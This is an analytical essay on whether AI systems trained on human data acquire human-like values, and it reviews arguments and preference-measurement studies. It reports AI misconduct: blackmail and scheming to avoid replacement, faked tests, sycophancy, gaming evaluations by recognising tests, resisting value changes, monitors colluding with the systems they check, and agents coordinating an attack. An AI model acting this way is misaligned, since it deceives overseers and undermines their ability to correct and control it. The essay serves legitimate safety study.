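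As with the counting arguments, though, the fact that a target is small doesn't prove that training will miss it. Long passages of *Hamlet* are a tiny fraction of possible texts, yet a language model that has learned from Shakespeare can reproduce them. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky and Soares, because reproducing the words for kindness is much easier than being kind, but they still have to explain why training would miss the target.

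The comparison with evolution is meant to explain why an AI might not share human values. It holds if AI training, like natural selection, rewards only outward results and leaves behind drives that produce those results under familiar conditions but different ones when conditions change.

Barnett and colleagues argue that the crucial difference between natural selection and AI training is what each can change. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns during its life. Engineers train a network by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would have affected the result and then adjusts all the parameters. Barnett and colleagues compare evolution to tuning a learning algorithm that then trains a network on its own. Such a network will predictably have quirks its tuner didn't foresee, but in their view this is weak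 evidence about a network that engineers train directly on data they have chosen.

The human genome has about 3 billion DNA bases, which can hold roughly 750 megabytes of information. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, more than a thousand times as much, and gradient descent can adjust all of them.

Carlsmith points out in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that natural selection also couldn't have made early humans care about genetic fitness as such, because they had no concept of it. An AI model learns what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean early in pretraining, so later training can use those concepts. Pope makes the same point in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*.

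Yudkowsky and Soares agree that gradient descent adjusts every parameter, but they think this makes AIs less likely to develop some of the best human qualities. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a page on their book's website, they argue that people owe these qualities partly to the small size of the genome. Our ancestors did better if others saw them as good friends. A genome is too small to hold a complete guide to faking friendship, so the simplest way to make someone look like a good friend was to make them one. People also had to seem honest before they were clever enough to work out when lying was safe. Gradient descent has room for vast numbers of separate conversational patterns, so it has much less need to produce real friendship or honesty to get the same appearance.

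This is a good reply to anyone who thinks finer control automatically produces better motives. Finer control gives developers more of whatever they reward, and if they reward seeming friendly, they may get a very detailed appearance of friendliness. But the reply also weakens the original comparison between natural selection and gradient descent. If the two differ so deeply that natural selection produced real friendship and gradient descent probably won't, then natural selection's failure to instil its target is weaker evidence that gradient descent will fail too.

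In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue about this dispute, a pessimist defends the comparison by arguing that human evolution is our only example of an outer optimisation process that produced a general intelligence. That is a reason to take the example seriously, and it does show that a process can reward one thing and produce a mind that wants another. But one example, from a process that differs from AI training in known ways, can't show that this happens nearly every time. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves note that evolution would almost certainly give different results if it ran again from around the jellyfish stage.

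*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares training an AI to breeding dogs. A breeder who wants gentle dogs watches how the puppies behave and breeds from the gentle ones. The analogy holds only if someone with a goal inspects the results and can recognise a failure, as AI developers do with ordinary faults. It suggests that developers will mostly get the traits they can see. It is less helpful for traits that a model could hide, since a dog doesn't behave gently in order to be chosen for breeding.

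### A person raised in a culture

Barnett and colleagues prefer to compare training with human learning, because both directly change the connections that determine behaviour. A person who grows up in a culture where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral will very probably come to think so too, and someone who knew what the culture taught could have predicted this.

The prediction is reliable partly because everyone in the example agrees. Pretraining data, however, come from people who condemn interest on loans, people who charge it and people who write textbooks about it. A model learns to continue text written by all of them, so pretraining alone doesn't give it one culture's opinion. Developers have to select a point of view afterwards, with much less training.

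The comparison also requires the learner to adopt the values it meets, not just learn about them. A child has reason to adopt them because it wants the approval of the people around it. A visiting anthropologist could learn everything about the same culture's attitude to charging interest without coming to share it. Whether a language model is more like the child or the anthropologist depends on what training does to its motives. Yudkowsky and Soares attack the optimists' case on this point.

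### Imitating people without becoming like them

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes an actress who learns to predict what each of the drunks in a bar will say. She may become extremely good at it, but she won't become drunk. Suppose someone kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions. If an adjustment made her drunk, she would start confusing one customer with another and her predictions would get worse, so the adjuster would undo it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a model trained to predict people is in the same position, because predicting many different people is a different task from being any one of them.

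They add that people have a shortcut for predicting each other's behavior. To guess how Alice will behave when she is angry, Bob can let himself feel a little angry and see what he wants to do. This works because Bob's brain is built like Alice's. A language model starts out with nothing like a human brain, so it probably predicts human behavior in some other way.

The example is convincing about drunkenness, which would make anybody worse at the job. But a kind actress can play a murderer well, and predicting people wouldn't force the adjuster to remove her kindness. So the argument doesn't show that training works against human motives in the same way.

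It also covers only prediction. Developers then train the model to play one character, a helpful assistant, in a huge number of conversations. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if a company trained a model on nothing but people's kindest words, the result might move them to tears and still be a performance. They accept that the actress could in principle come to resemble her role, but say this claim would need an argument.

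One experiment offers a little support for such an argument. Betley and colleagues trained language models to write flawed computer code, and the models also began calling themselves Nazis and behaving badly in other ways. Different kinds of bad behaviour seem to be connected inside these models, which would make sense if the models had learned a general notion of a bad character. If so, training a model to be good in one respect might make it better in others.

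In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call this result a minor positive update. They doubt that the model's notion of goodness is accurate, and suggest that it may give too much weight to what is socially acceptable. Llama 2, for instance, refused to explain how to gut a fish on the grounds that the request was unethical. They also point out that light training can make a model profess either virtue or vice, depending on the direction of the training. This partly undercuts their own example of the actress. An actress has stable motives behind her roles, but if a model's behaviour changes so easily, it isn't clear that it has any settled motives for the role to hide.

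### Whether AI misconduct looks human

In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour that they think fit the theory of "alien drives":

- an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 schemed, blackmailed people and left itself secret notes;
- nine out of ten models in an invented scenario showed, or acted out, a willingness to kill someone rather than undergo an update;
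- Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on programming tasks by faking the tests;
- xAI's Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler";
- ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update;
- chatbots fed users' delusions, in some cases with psychosis or suicide as the outcome.

Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this is distinctly human behaviour, since Hitler was human and people also blackmail, cheat and flatter. They say the list fits a theory of "human drives" better, and that most chatbots, like most people, rarely do such things.

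The list is weaker evidence for either side than that side claims. Threatening someone to avoid being replaced would make sense for almost any agent with plans for the future, including a human, so it hardly favours one theory. Sycophancy and faked tests may show only that training rewarded them. The remarks about Hitler look like something a model absorbed from human writing, but an alien mind that had learned to imitate people could also make them.

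Yudkowsky and Soares also give odder examples, which the six leave out. Two chatbots left to talk to each other may drift into gibberish. GPT-5 wrote dreadful prose that other models judged delightful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, playing the video game *Minecraft*, repeatedly walled other players into a small box to protect them. These are harder to explain as ordinary human failings, though in the last one the model pursued a recognisable aim very badly. Barnett and colleagues discount the strange behaviour that appears when people feed a model bizarre inputs to break its rules, because they see no reason to expect future AIs to operate in environments designed to make them fail.

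Carlsmith complains that people who worry about alignment often use this evidence selectively. If a chatbot's bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations suggests that alignment is hard, good behaviour in such situations should suggest that it is easier. He notes that when current models deceive people or resist being shut down, they mostly do so for reasons people can understand, such as finishing a task or preventing harm. He still finds it quite plausible that their motives would look alien to anyone who really understood them, and he finds some of their written reasoning creepy.

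Even if the misconduct is thoroughly human, that is limited comfort. One reader of the Mechanize essay called the dispute over alien preferences a red herring. People's preferences overlap only in part, and the reader thought that a single human who became superintelligent would also bring a high risk of disaster, probably for selfish reasons. Barnett and colleagues argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans, as Yudkowsky and Soares seem willing to do, should also accept AIs that are morally similar to humans. The reader wouldn't accept superintelligent humans in the first place, at least not one person with unchecked power. A purchasing system that took bribes out of something like greed would be easier to understand than one that took them for an alien reason, but it would lose the ministry just as much money.

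### Human concepts as a target for training

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth gave a more optimistic account of how training shapes an AI, starting from the concepts a model learns. In his example, a simulation of every molecule in a forest would contain all the information about its trees, but nobody could easily find the trees in it. Neural networks that learn to predict images, by contrast, often have a single neuron, or a simple combination of a few, that responds to trees.

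Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction. It keeps the information about a lump of matter that is useful for predicting things far away, and drops details such as the exact pattern of the bark. A system that can't keep track of every molecule needs summaries like this, so many different systems will arrive at the same ones. He expects "human" to be another natural abstraction that includes human values, just as "tree" includes a branching pattern. He gave a 70% chance that networks trained to predict will contain a simple representation of human values.

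Developers then train the network on feedback about what people want. Such feedback is always an imperfect stand-in for human values. A network that learned exactly how people produce the feedback would score best, and would learn to please them even where they are mistaken. But suppose the feedback is good enough to suggest human values and too noisy to reveal how people produced it. The easiest way to do well might then be to use the concept of human values that the network already has. Wentworth acknowledges that feedback of just the right quality may not exist. He also worries that developers will try many versions and keep those that look right, which would favour systems that are good at looking right. He put the chance of success at 10–20%, assuming that the representation exists. Overall, that makes

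$$0.7 \times 0.10 = 0.07 \quad\text{to}\quad 0.7 \times 0.20 = 0.14,$$

or about 10%, and he guessed half that for the long term.

Wentworth thought that AIs would probably learn a good concept of human values, but he did not expect them to pursue those values. He wrote before companies had released chatbots trained on human feedback, so his lower figure doesn't reflect how well such training has worked since.

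In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth guesses that Yudkowsky mainly differs from him by expecting AIs to use concepts alien to ours, at least where it matters. When Wentworth changes only that assumption, he reaches roughly Yudkowsky's conclusions. Researchers can partly test whether AIs use alien concepts by looking inside models. Carlsmith reports that they often find concepts people can recognise, but warns that they are more likely to notice those than unrecognisable ones.

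### Reward without social instincts

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of future AIs that would learn as the brain does, thinks the effect of human data will fade. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, he argues that an AI choosing its actions at random could not do something as difficult as founding a company and running it for years. He thinks only two explanations for such an ability work in practice. Either the AI imitates people who know how to do such things, or it has desires about the future and searches for actions that will fulfil them.

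Reinforcement learning and planning algorithms carry out the second kind of search, and Byrnes argues that they are ruthless by default because they use any means that the objective doesn't penalise. Such a system might forcibly drug a person if its objective is to make them happy. If it loses points for lying, it learns to avoid getting caught.

Humans also learn from rewards and plan ahead, but most aren't callous. Byrnes credits their evolved social instincts. *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* describes the brain's built-in reward function, in which pain is bad, eating when hungry is good, and dozens of other innate drives play a part. Because of their social instincts, people find it strange and disturbing when someone treats others as mere equipment, like a car engine. Byrnes thinks an agent that learns from rewards but lacks such instincts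 would normally see others this way, and he says nobody yet knows how to give an AI the equivalent.

Byrnes doesn't expect today's language models to be ruthless by default, because he believes they owe nearly all their abilities to imitation, and the people they imitate mostly aren't ruthless. But he doubts that imitation can take an AI far beyond what people already know. Humans created science and industry with the same brains they had in the Stone Age, and without anyone supplying new training data. Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. He argues that to make similar progress, they would have to select new ideas by whether they worked, or errors would pile up. This selection would gradually replace the influence of the human text they learned from.

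A reader objected that people sealed in the same box would also keep the ideas that worked, but wouldn't become ruthless, because they would still have their social instincts. A model that had acquired something similar by imitation might keep it while learning new things. The reader still thought that developers would probably produce ruthless agents by accident, and noted that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training.

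The disagreement is about whether motives that a model picks up from human data survive long training on results. Much of Byrnes's evidence for ruthlessness comes from systems built before language models became dominant. Those systems didn't start from human writing, so the evidence is stronger for an AI that learns from reward alone than for one that starts by imitating people. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he says that many of the reasons for feeling good about language models have been getting less applicable, though he doesn't consider the problem quite as intractable as Yudkowsky does. The purchasing system's officials should at least ask how much of its skill comes from imitating human buyers and how much from practice at getting a high score.

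### How far one fact about origin moves an estimate

Suppose the two officials with starting probabilities of 50% and 1% were thinking of AIs in general, and now learn that the purchasing system learned mainly from human writing. With invented numbers, they judge that 90% of AIs with human-like values would have this origin, compared with 15% of other AIs. The fact is six times as likely if the system's values are human-like, so each official multiplies the odds by six:

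$$1:1 \to 6:1 \approx 86\%, \qquad 1:99 \to 6:99 \approx 6\%.$$

A third official gives human-like values a starting probability of one in a billion, because there are so many possible goals, and ends at six in a billion. Even if the fact were a million times as likely with human-like values as without them, this official would reach only about 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares's monkeys are a similar case, in which an enormous improvement makes no practical difference. Anyone who thinks that conclusion is wrong should question the starting figure before the evidence.

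The officials must also avoid counting the same fact twice. If the first official said 50% because modern AIs learn from human writing, hearing that this one did is no reason to go higher. Facts about the AI's origin can also change how much their other evidence counts. They had treated the clean test record as tripling the odds of human-like values. But if the developer trained the system on very similar tests, a system with alien values would probably have passed them too, so the record should hardly change the odds.

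## Checking the assumption against the measured preferences of current models

Knowing how the developer made the purchasing system gives the officials a rough idea of what it might want. They can also question it or watch what it chooses, and compare the results with what people choose. Researchers have done this with many language models. They measure preferences in the economist's sense, meaning patterns in what an agent picks. An agent can show such a pattern without wanting anything for its own sake, so measured preferences are only indirect evidence about values.

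### Turning choices into a ranking

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured language models' preferences by offering them two options at a time and recording which they chose. The prompt describes two states of the world, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and tells the model to answer only "A" or "B". They asked most questions ten times and also swapped the order of the two options. A program then chose more pairs to ask about, concentrating on outcomes that seemed close in value or had come up rarely.

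The next step is to find numbers that explain the choices. The method goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 law of comparative judgment, as *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) explains. Each outcome gets a utility that varies a little from one occasion to the next, with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model picks *x* over *y* is then

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

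where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below *z*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the officials ask the purchasing system to compare three outcomes: the ministry saves a million on road repairs, a small firm wins its first public contract, and a supplier sends the office a fruit basket. The system picks the saving over the contract 84% of the time, and the contract over the basket 84% of the time. Since Φ(1) is about 0.84, utilities of 2, 1 and 0 fit these answers if each variance is 1/2. The system should then pick the saving over the basket with probability Φ(2), or about 98%, which the officials can test by asking it to compare those two. If the result is near 98%, one ranking explains all three results. If the system usually picks the basket, its preferences are circular and no set of utilities will fit them well.

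Swapping the order of the options matters because a model with no preference may always give the same letter. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a car or $3,000, it answered "A" in both orders. It consistently chose the money when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. They therefore count "always A" as indifference, and found that this made the fitted utilities much better at predicting choices left out of the fitting.

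### Coherent preferences, and some odd ones

Mazeika and colleagues tested the preferences of 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models over 500 outcomes. Larger models were more consistent. Their preferences were circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A) less than 1% of the time, and a single set of utilities fitted to each model predicted larger models' choices more accurately than small models' choices. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

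The researchers could also predict the utilities from activity inside the models, again more accurately in larger ones. This limited mechanistic evidence suggests that the rankings are more than an accident of how a model outputs letters. But a model could represent how it will rank an outcome without using that representation for anything else.

Coherence doesn't make preferences human-like, since a perfect paperclip maximiser would be perfectly coherent. To see what the models cared about, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different quantities of various goods, including lives in different countries, and fitted a curve to each:

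$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X.$$

They calculated from these curves that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and ten Christian lives for one atheist life. The model also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

The ratios need some care. If *a* is the same for both countries, one life in the first is worth *N* in the second when

$$\ln N = \frac{b_1 - b_2}{a}.$$

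A small *a* means the number of lives has little effect on the model's choices, and it turns even a slight preference between countries into a very large ratio. So "ten for one" may partly reflect weak sensitivity to numbers. It is still a bad result, because anyone who valued lives equally would choose ten lives over one.

Most people wouldn't defend these preferences, but they are less alien than wanting paperclips would be. People invented the categories of nationality and religion, and have often valued lives unequally because of them. Most people also care more about their own wellbeing than a stranger's. An AI could have learned these preferences from us and still be dangerous. In other results, larger models more strongly opposed outcomes that gave an AI coercive power, but were also less willing to have their own values changed.

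The fitted utilities also became more alike as models grew, even across developers. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping pretraining data is the reason. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because the list of outcomes includes both receiving ten dollars and an asteroid devastating the Earth. *Utility Engineering* doesn't report how closely two people agree on the same list, which we would need to know to judge how impressive the models' agreement is. Its political comparisons used politicians simulated by a language model instead of real respondents.

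### How much the answers depend on the question

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the preferences researchers measured in models came from the design of the questionnaires. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They varied only whether the answer options were in ascending or descending order, and whether the model had to reply with a number or the full text. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries' answers, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

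In a second experiment, the models evaluated cover letters for technology jobs. GPT-4o had rewritten each letter in two opposite styles, such as individualist and collectivist. Khan and colleagues varied whether a model compared the letters or rated them separately, how many points the rating scale had, whether the model gave reasons first, and whether it played a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. The effects varied widely. Asking for reasons had an effect of 0.77 on preferences between long-term and short-term outlooks, but only 0.015 on preferences about hierarchy. Changing the number of points on the scale never had an effect above 0.09.

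Models were also told to answer as people from a particular country would. With one prompt, the models' answers were on average 6.1 times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from each other. With a prompt optimised by a program, the ratio fell to 1.9. The models still answered unlike people from any of the countries, but most of the apparent gap came from the choice of prompt.

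In their most pointed test, they asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option. It ranked some countries above others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. They then added a fifth option, "No preference", and GPT-4o chose it for every pair. A researcher could therefore describe the model as prejudiced or as perfectly fair, depending on which result they published.

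GPT-4o may be indifferent and fall back on some trivial association when forced to choose. Or it may have a real bias and have learned, as a prejudiced person might, that "no preference" is the respectable answer. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and didn't recalculate the exchange rates, so their test doesn't explain why a model that was only breaking ties would give up ten lives for one.

Mazeika and colleagues had run their own checks, translating their questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, rewording the question, relabelling the options and placing it within long programming logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version barely changed. Both teams can be right, because a ranking of 500 very different outcomes can survive a change of wording, while a close comparison depends on the options available. Broad patterns therefore deserve more trust than any single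 shocking result when checking the default assumption. Khan and colleagues say that they haven't shown such evaluations to be fundamentally invalid. They also compared the effect of format on models with differences between countries, not with the effect of format on people, so their experiments don't show that people would have been more consistent.

### Whether a preference works as a motive

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.4, from ten developers. Because a model can name an option without having to act on it, the study made each model carry out, or at least begin, the task it picked. The models were more inclined to choose the short version of a task when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. As in the earlier study, more capable models had more coherent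 preferences.

The models also avoided questions whose honest answer the person asking wouldn't want to hear. The effect was 310 points on the Elo scale, which chess players use for ratings. If two questions were otherwise alike, a model would pick the one with the unwelcome answer with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{310/400}} \approx 0.14.$$

This would worry the ministry more than a dislike of sorting would. A purchasing system with the same habit might never lie about a minister's favourite supplier, but it might put off reviewing that supplier's files.

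Dislike of tedium sounds very human, and a model could have picked it up from people's complaints about tedious work. Wang and colleagues call several of these preferences emergent because the aims of training don't easily explain them. Preferences among kinds of question were largely similar across models, with a typical rank correlation of 0.79, but preferences among kinds of paid work were less similar, at around 0.5 to 0.6.

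A model may reliably choose an outcome and still not work for it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first repeated the forced-choice method on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. Utilities fitted to some of the choices predicted 94% of the rest. They then asked each model to write an essay, a grant abstract, an incident report or a translation, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Other language models judged the work without knowing which kind of outcome the writer had been promised.

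Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, since their work won 76.8% of the time when the prompt stressed the importance of the competition. The sponsor did have some effect, because work for a plainly harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against work with no stated cause.

The main result has innocent explanations. A model might not believe the sponsor is real, or it might work equally well for any sponsor, as a conscientious translator does for a charity she likes and one she finds dull. But the experiment shows that we can't assume a model that ranks *x* above *y* will try to bring about *x*. That weakens the alarming reading of *Utility Engineering*, and equally weakens any reassurance from a model that ranks outcomes as a decent person would.

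### Comparing models with human populations

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 106 language models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, which has asked people about religion, family, work and politics since 1981, mostly in face-to-face interviews. Each model answered 150,000 queries. The researchers scored both people and models on ten basic values from the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including benevolence, power and tradition, and measured how far each model's scores were from the human average.

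| | Distance from the human average |
|---|---|
| Hunyuan 7B | 0.410 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.608 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.643 |
| GPT-5 | 0.974 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.505 |

Zhang and colleagues report an average distance of 0.527 between people. By that standard, the two Claude models, both from 2026, are slightly unusual, and most other leading models are well outside the normal range. This standard makes the models look more typical than they are, because a person is usually closer to the average than to another person, as in the earlier yes-or-no survey.

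Most of the leading models were most similar to a group that makes up about a tenth of the respondents and scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. Zhang and colleagues think training has amplified whatever sounds most positive. But a model close to the average doesn't necessarily have good values. Hunyuan 7B, a small model, was closer to the average than any of the leading ones, and a model can end up near an average by answering inconsistently.

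Zhang and colleagues also emphasise how little each model's answers vary, which they describe as a crystallised core of values. In several cases, the spread was smaller than in any country they studied, but this compares one model's repeated answers with the answers of many different people. One person who filled in the same survey a thousand times would also give less varied answers than a whole country. A sounder finding is that the answers changed with context. Prompts about social norms shifted eight of the ten values, while benevolence and universalism, the values most concerned with other people's welfare, moved very little.

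Models look more like people in their responses to moral dilemmas. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) compares the values in people's and models' suggestions for a way out of a dilemma. Protection and justice were the most common values for both people, at 20% each, and GPT-5, at 22.7% each. The two differed on less common values. Respect accounted for 9.3% of GPT-5's suggestions and 1.3% of people's, and adaptability for none of GPT-5's and 6% of people's.

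Models can also share a ranking when their preferences are very weak. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026), ten leading models chose between acts connected with care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity. Sanctity came last for every model, and authority came first for eight. But the average gap between the two was only 47 Elo points, which means a model would choose an act connected with authority over one connected with sanctity about 57% of the time.

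*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) tested the most recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1, on a slightly different question: how well they predict other people. The models rated possible motives in a scenario while playing a series of invented people, and their ratings showed the bias described in the title. Taking too favorable a view of human motives is a mistake in understanding that a model could make whatever its own values were. It would still matter to the ministry, since a purchasing system that underestimates malice will be easier to cheat.

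### Values in real conversations

Users rarely ask about values the way a survey does. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude models responded to real users. The study took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for judgement more than facts. Claude models then labelled the values in each reply. For example, if a user complained that a job didn't match its description and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency".

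The researchers found 3,307 different values. The most common were helpfulness (23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). Claude strongly or mildly supported the user's values in about 43% of conversations and resisted them in 5.4%. It resisted strongly mostly when users wanted something harmful or unethical, and was then more likely to state its principles openly. Labels such as "dominance" and "amorality" were very rare, and some led the team to users who had bypassed the model's safeguards.

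This is good evidence about how Claude behaved, and human reviewers agreed with 98.8% of the labels they checked, but it is much weaker evidence about what Claude valued. Huang and colleagues count any consideration that seems to influence a reply as a value, so a receptionist who was polite all day would score high on politeness whether or not she cared about it. The researchers acknowledge that conversations alone can't fully reveal underlying values. Using Claude to judge Claude may also bias the labels towards the virtues its developer trains for.

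### What good behaviour leaves open

If a model had ranked outcomes, answered surveys and treated users exactly as a thoughtful person would, those results would rule out many motives, such as an open preference for paperclips over people. But they wouldn't rule out the AI that makes diamonds now in order to calculate digits of pi later, or a model that has no lasting aims and produces whatever a decent character would say next.

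A model may also recognise a test. A question about whether to save a child or the weights of an AI model, to be answered with one letter, doesn't look like anything a customer would send. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI with alien values has an 80% chance of realising that an entire survey is a test and giving the answers its developers want. It will then pass at least 80% of the time. An AI with human-like values can't pass more than 100% of the time, so

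$$\frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{human-like})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{alien})} \le \frac{1}{0.8} = 1.25.$$

The official who began at 50% can rise only to about 56%, and the one who began at 1% only to about 1.25%. Another thousand questions wouldn't help, because an AI that has identified the survey's purpose will answer those correctly too. Records of real use are better in this respect, provided the model can't detect that anyone will check them.

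Even if no model ever pretended, everyday cases would have another limit, because they leave out the extreme options on which agents with slightly different values would disagree. Two agents can agree about every invoice the ministry has ever received and still disagree completely about what to do with a planet. Researchers can describe extreme options in a prompt, as Mazeika and colleagues did with outcomes that gave an AI coercive power. But the model answering has no such power and is only choosing a letter, so its answer may not show what it would do with that power.

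### The same doubt about people

Optimists can reply that the same doubt applies to people, as Barnett and colleagues did with the example of the coworker's cookies. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes the long-known gap between what people say they prefer and what they do. It cites a study of two experiments in which about half of the participants made choices that standard theories of rational preference can't explain. If unstable survey answers proved that a model had no values, they would prove the same about many people.

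The reply works against anyone who demands a standard of proof from AI that no person could meet, since ministries employ people without it.

Survey answers are weaker evidence about language models than about people. Researchers can check people's answers against how they vote, what they give away and whether they steal, and they have had decades to learn which answers predict anything. With language models this work has barely begun, and the check by Zhou and Ackerman found no link where one might have expected it. People also learn to say the right thing, but developers directly adjust a model's internals based on how it answers questions. Copies of one purchasing system may also share the same hidden flaw, whereas the officials in a ministry differ in character and some may report the others.

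The comparison between AIs and people still holds when great power is at stake, but it gives little reason for optimism. We can infer almost nothing from a clerk's honest expense claims about how he would behave as an absolute ruler, and history gives plenty of reason to worry about people in that position. If we treated an AI as we would treat a person with the same record, we would let it handle invoices but would not give it control of the treasury.

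## Judging whether AI systems share values with one another

The ministry's officials could use a second AI system to check the purchasing system's work. To choose one, they need another default assumption about how far AI systems share values, this time with one another. If the two systems share values that differ from the ministry's, the checker may approve orders that it ought to stop. If the systems have different values, the checker has less reason to approve those orders, though its own values could also be bad.

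An assumption about how close AIs are to people only partly answers this. Suppose one could measure the difference between two agents' values as a distance, *d*, that behaves like distance on a map. For two AIs, *A* and *B*, and a typical human, *H*,

$$|d(A,H) - d(B,H)| \le d(A,B) \le d(A,H) + d(B,H).$$

If two AIs' values are each within one unit of human values, they are within two units of each other. If both are exactly 100 units from human values, they could be anywhere from 0 to 200 units apart. Someone who expects AIs to have human-like values should therefore expect those values to be fairly similar to one another, while someone who expects alien values still has to ask whether AIs will all be alien in the same way.

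### Copies, relatives and rivals

The checker could be a second copy of the purchasing system, another model from the same developer, or a competitor's model.

Two copies of a model have the same parameters, so they share any values that the parameters alone determine. People can be sure of this without knowing what those values are. The copies may still act differently because they receive different instructions and read different files. If a model's aims depend heavily on its instructions, even copies could pursue different aims.

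Models from the same family usually share much of their training data, and developers sometimes build several models on the same pretrained network. Whether such models share values depends on which stage of training shaped those values. If it was pretraining, two models built on the same network will probably have similar values, but if it was post-training, a change in the rewards between versions could make their values differ.

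Models from different developers have no parameters in common. They have learned from overlapping collections of human writing by broadly similar methods, but with different rewards and rules. Assuming they share values means assuming that the common influences outweigh the different ones. Knowing that copies of one model share values doesn't help answer this question, and finding very different values in two rival models would be no reason to doubt that copies share theirs.

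These differences affect the risk of using many systems at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that any given model has a 5% chance of having values that would lead it to defraud the ministry. If twenty departments use copies of one model, there is a 5% chance that all twenty systems are bad and a 95% chance that none is. If they use twenty models whose values are independent, the chance that at least one is bad is

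$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64,$$

but the chance that all twenty are bad is practically zero. Real models from different developers probably fall somewhere in between, since they have some influences in common.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the evaluation group METR, describes a security incident at OpenAI in which about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work separately began exchanging messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on the company Hugging Face, including over 90% of the 533 already established on their message board. About 95% of the attackers were instances of one model, which suggests that copies can act very uniformly. But the attackers also had similar tasks, read one another's requests and may have learned to collaborate in training, so their joint action is not clear evidence of shared values.

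### The same kind of goal, opposed interests

Two agents can have identical values and still want opposite outcomes. Imagine two copies of the purchasing system dividing a budget, with a fraction *a* going to the first copy and the rest to the second. If both want the ministry to get the most for its money, and both have the same information, they will agree on the best division. But if each wants as much of the budget as possible for itself, their utilities are

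$$U_1 = a, \qquad U_2 = 1 - a,$$

and every gain for one is a loss for the other. The same description fits both copies, "it wants the budget for itself", but "itself" refers to a different system each time. Two princes who both want to be king are in the same position.

Agents with different values may have less to fight about. An AI that cares only about coral reefs has no reason to fight one that cares only about Alpine meadows until both need the same money. That may well happen, because money and power are useful for so many goals. Knowing that two AIs would both seek power therefore isn't enough to predict whether they would be allies or competitors.

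It is also unclear what an AI would count as itself. It might care about the particular running process, the parameters it shares with every copy, or its developer's models in general. A copy that cared about its parameters could accept being switched off as long as another copy kept running, while one that cared about its own process would have a reason to compete with other copies.

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' preferences are more alike, but the finding is harder to interpret because some of the outcomes the models ranked were gifts to "you", meaning whichever model was answering. Two models that both rank a gift of money highly count as agreeing, even though they might compete for the money.

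### Whether AIs would coordinate

Some AI risk researchers expect advanced AIs to coordinate with one another much better than humans do. One reason is that developers train AIs in similar ways, which may give the AIs similar aims. Another is that AIs might be able to merge. If two AIs each had an explicit utility function, a formula for scoring outcomes, they could build a successor that maximised a weighted sum of the two.

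Suppose one AI wants paperclips and another wants staples, and together they control 100 tons of steel. If they fight, they will destroy 30 tons, and each has an even chance of winning the rest, so each would get 35 tons on average. If they instead build a successor that splits the steel evenly, each goal gets 50 tons. Two countries could reach a similar bargain by treaty, but either could break it later. Once the AIs have handed everything to the successor, neither has the power to break the deal.

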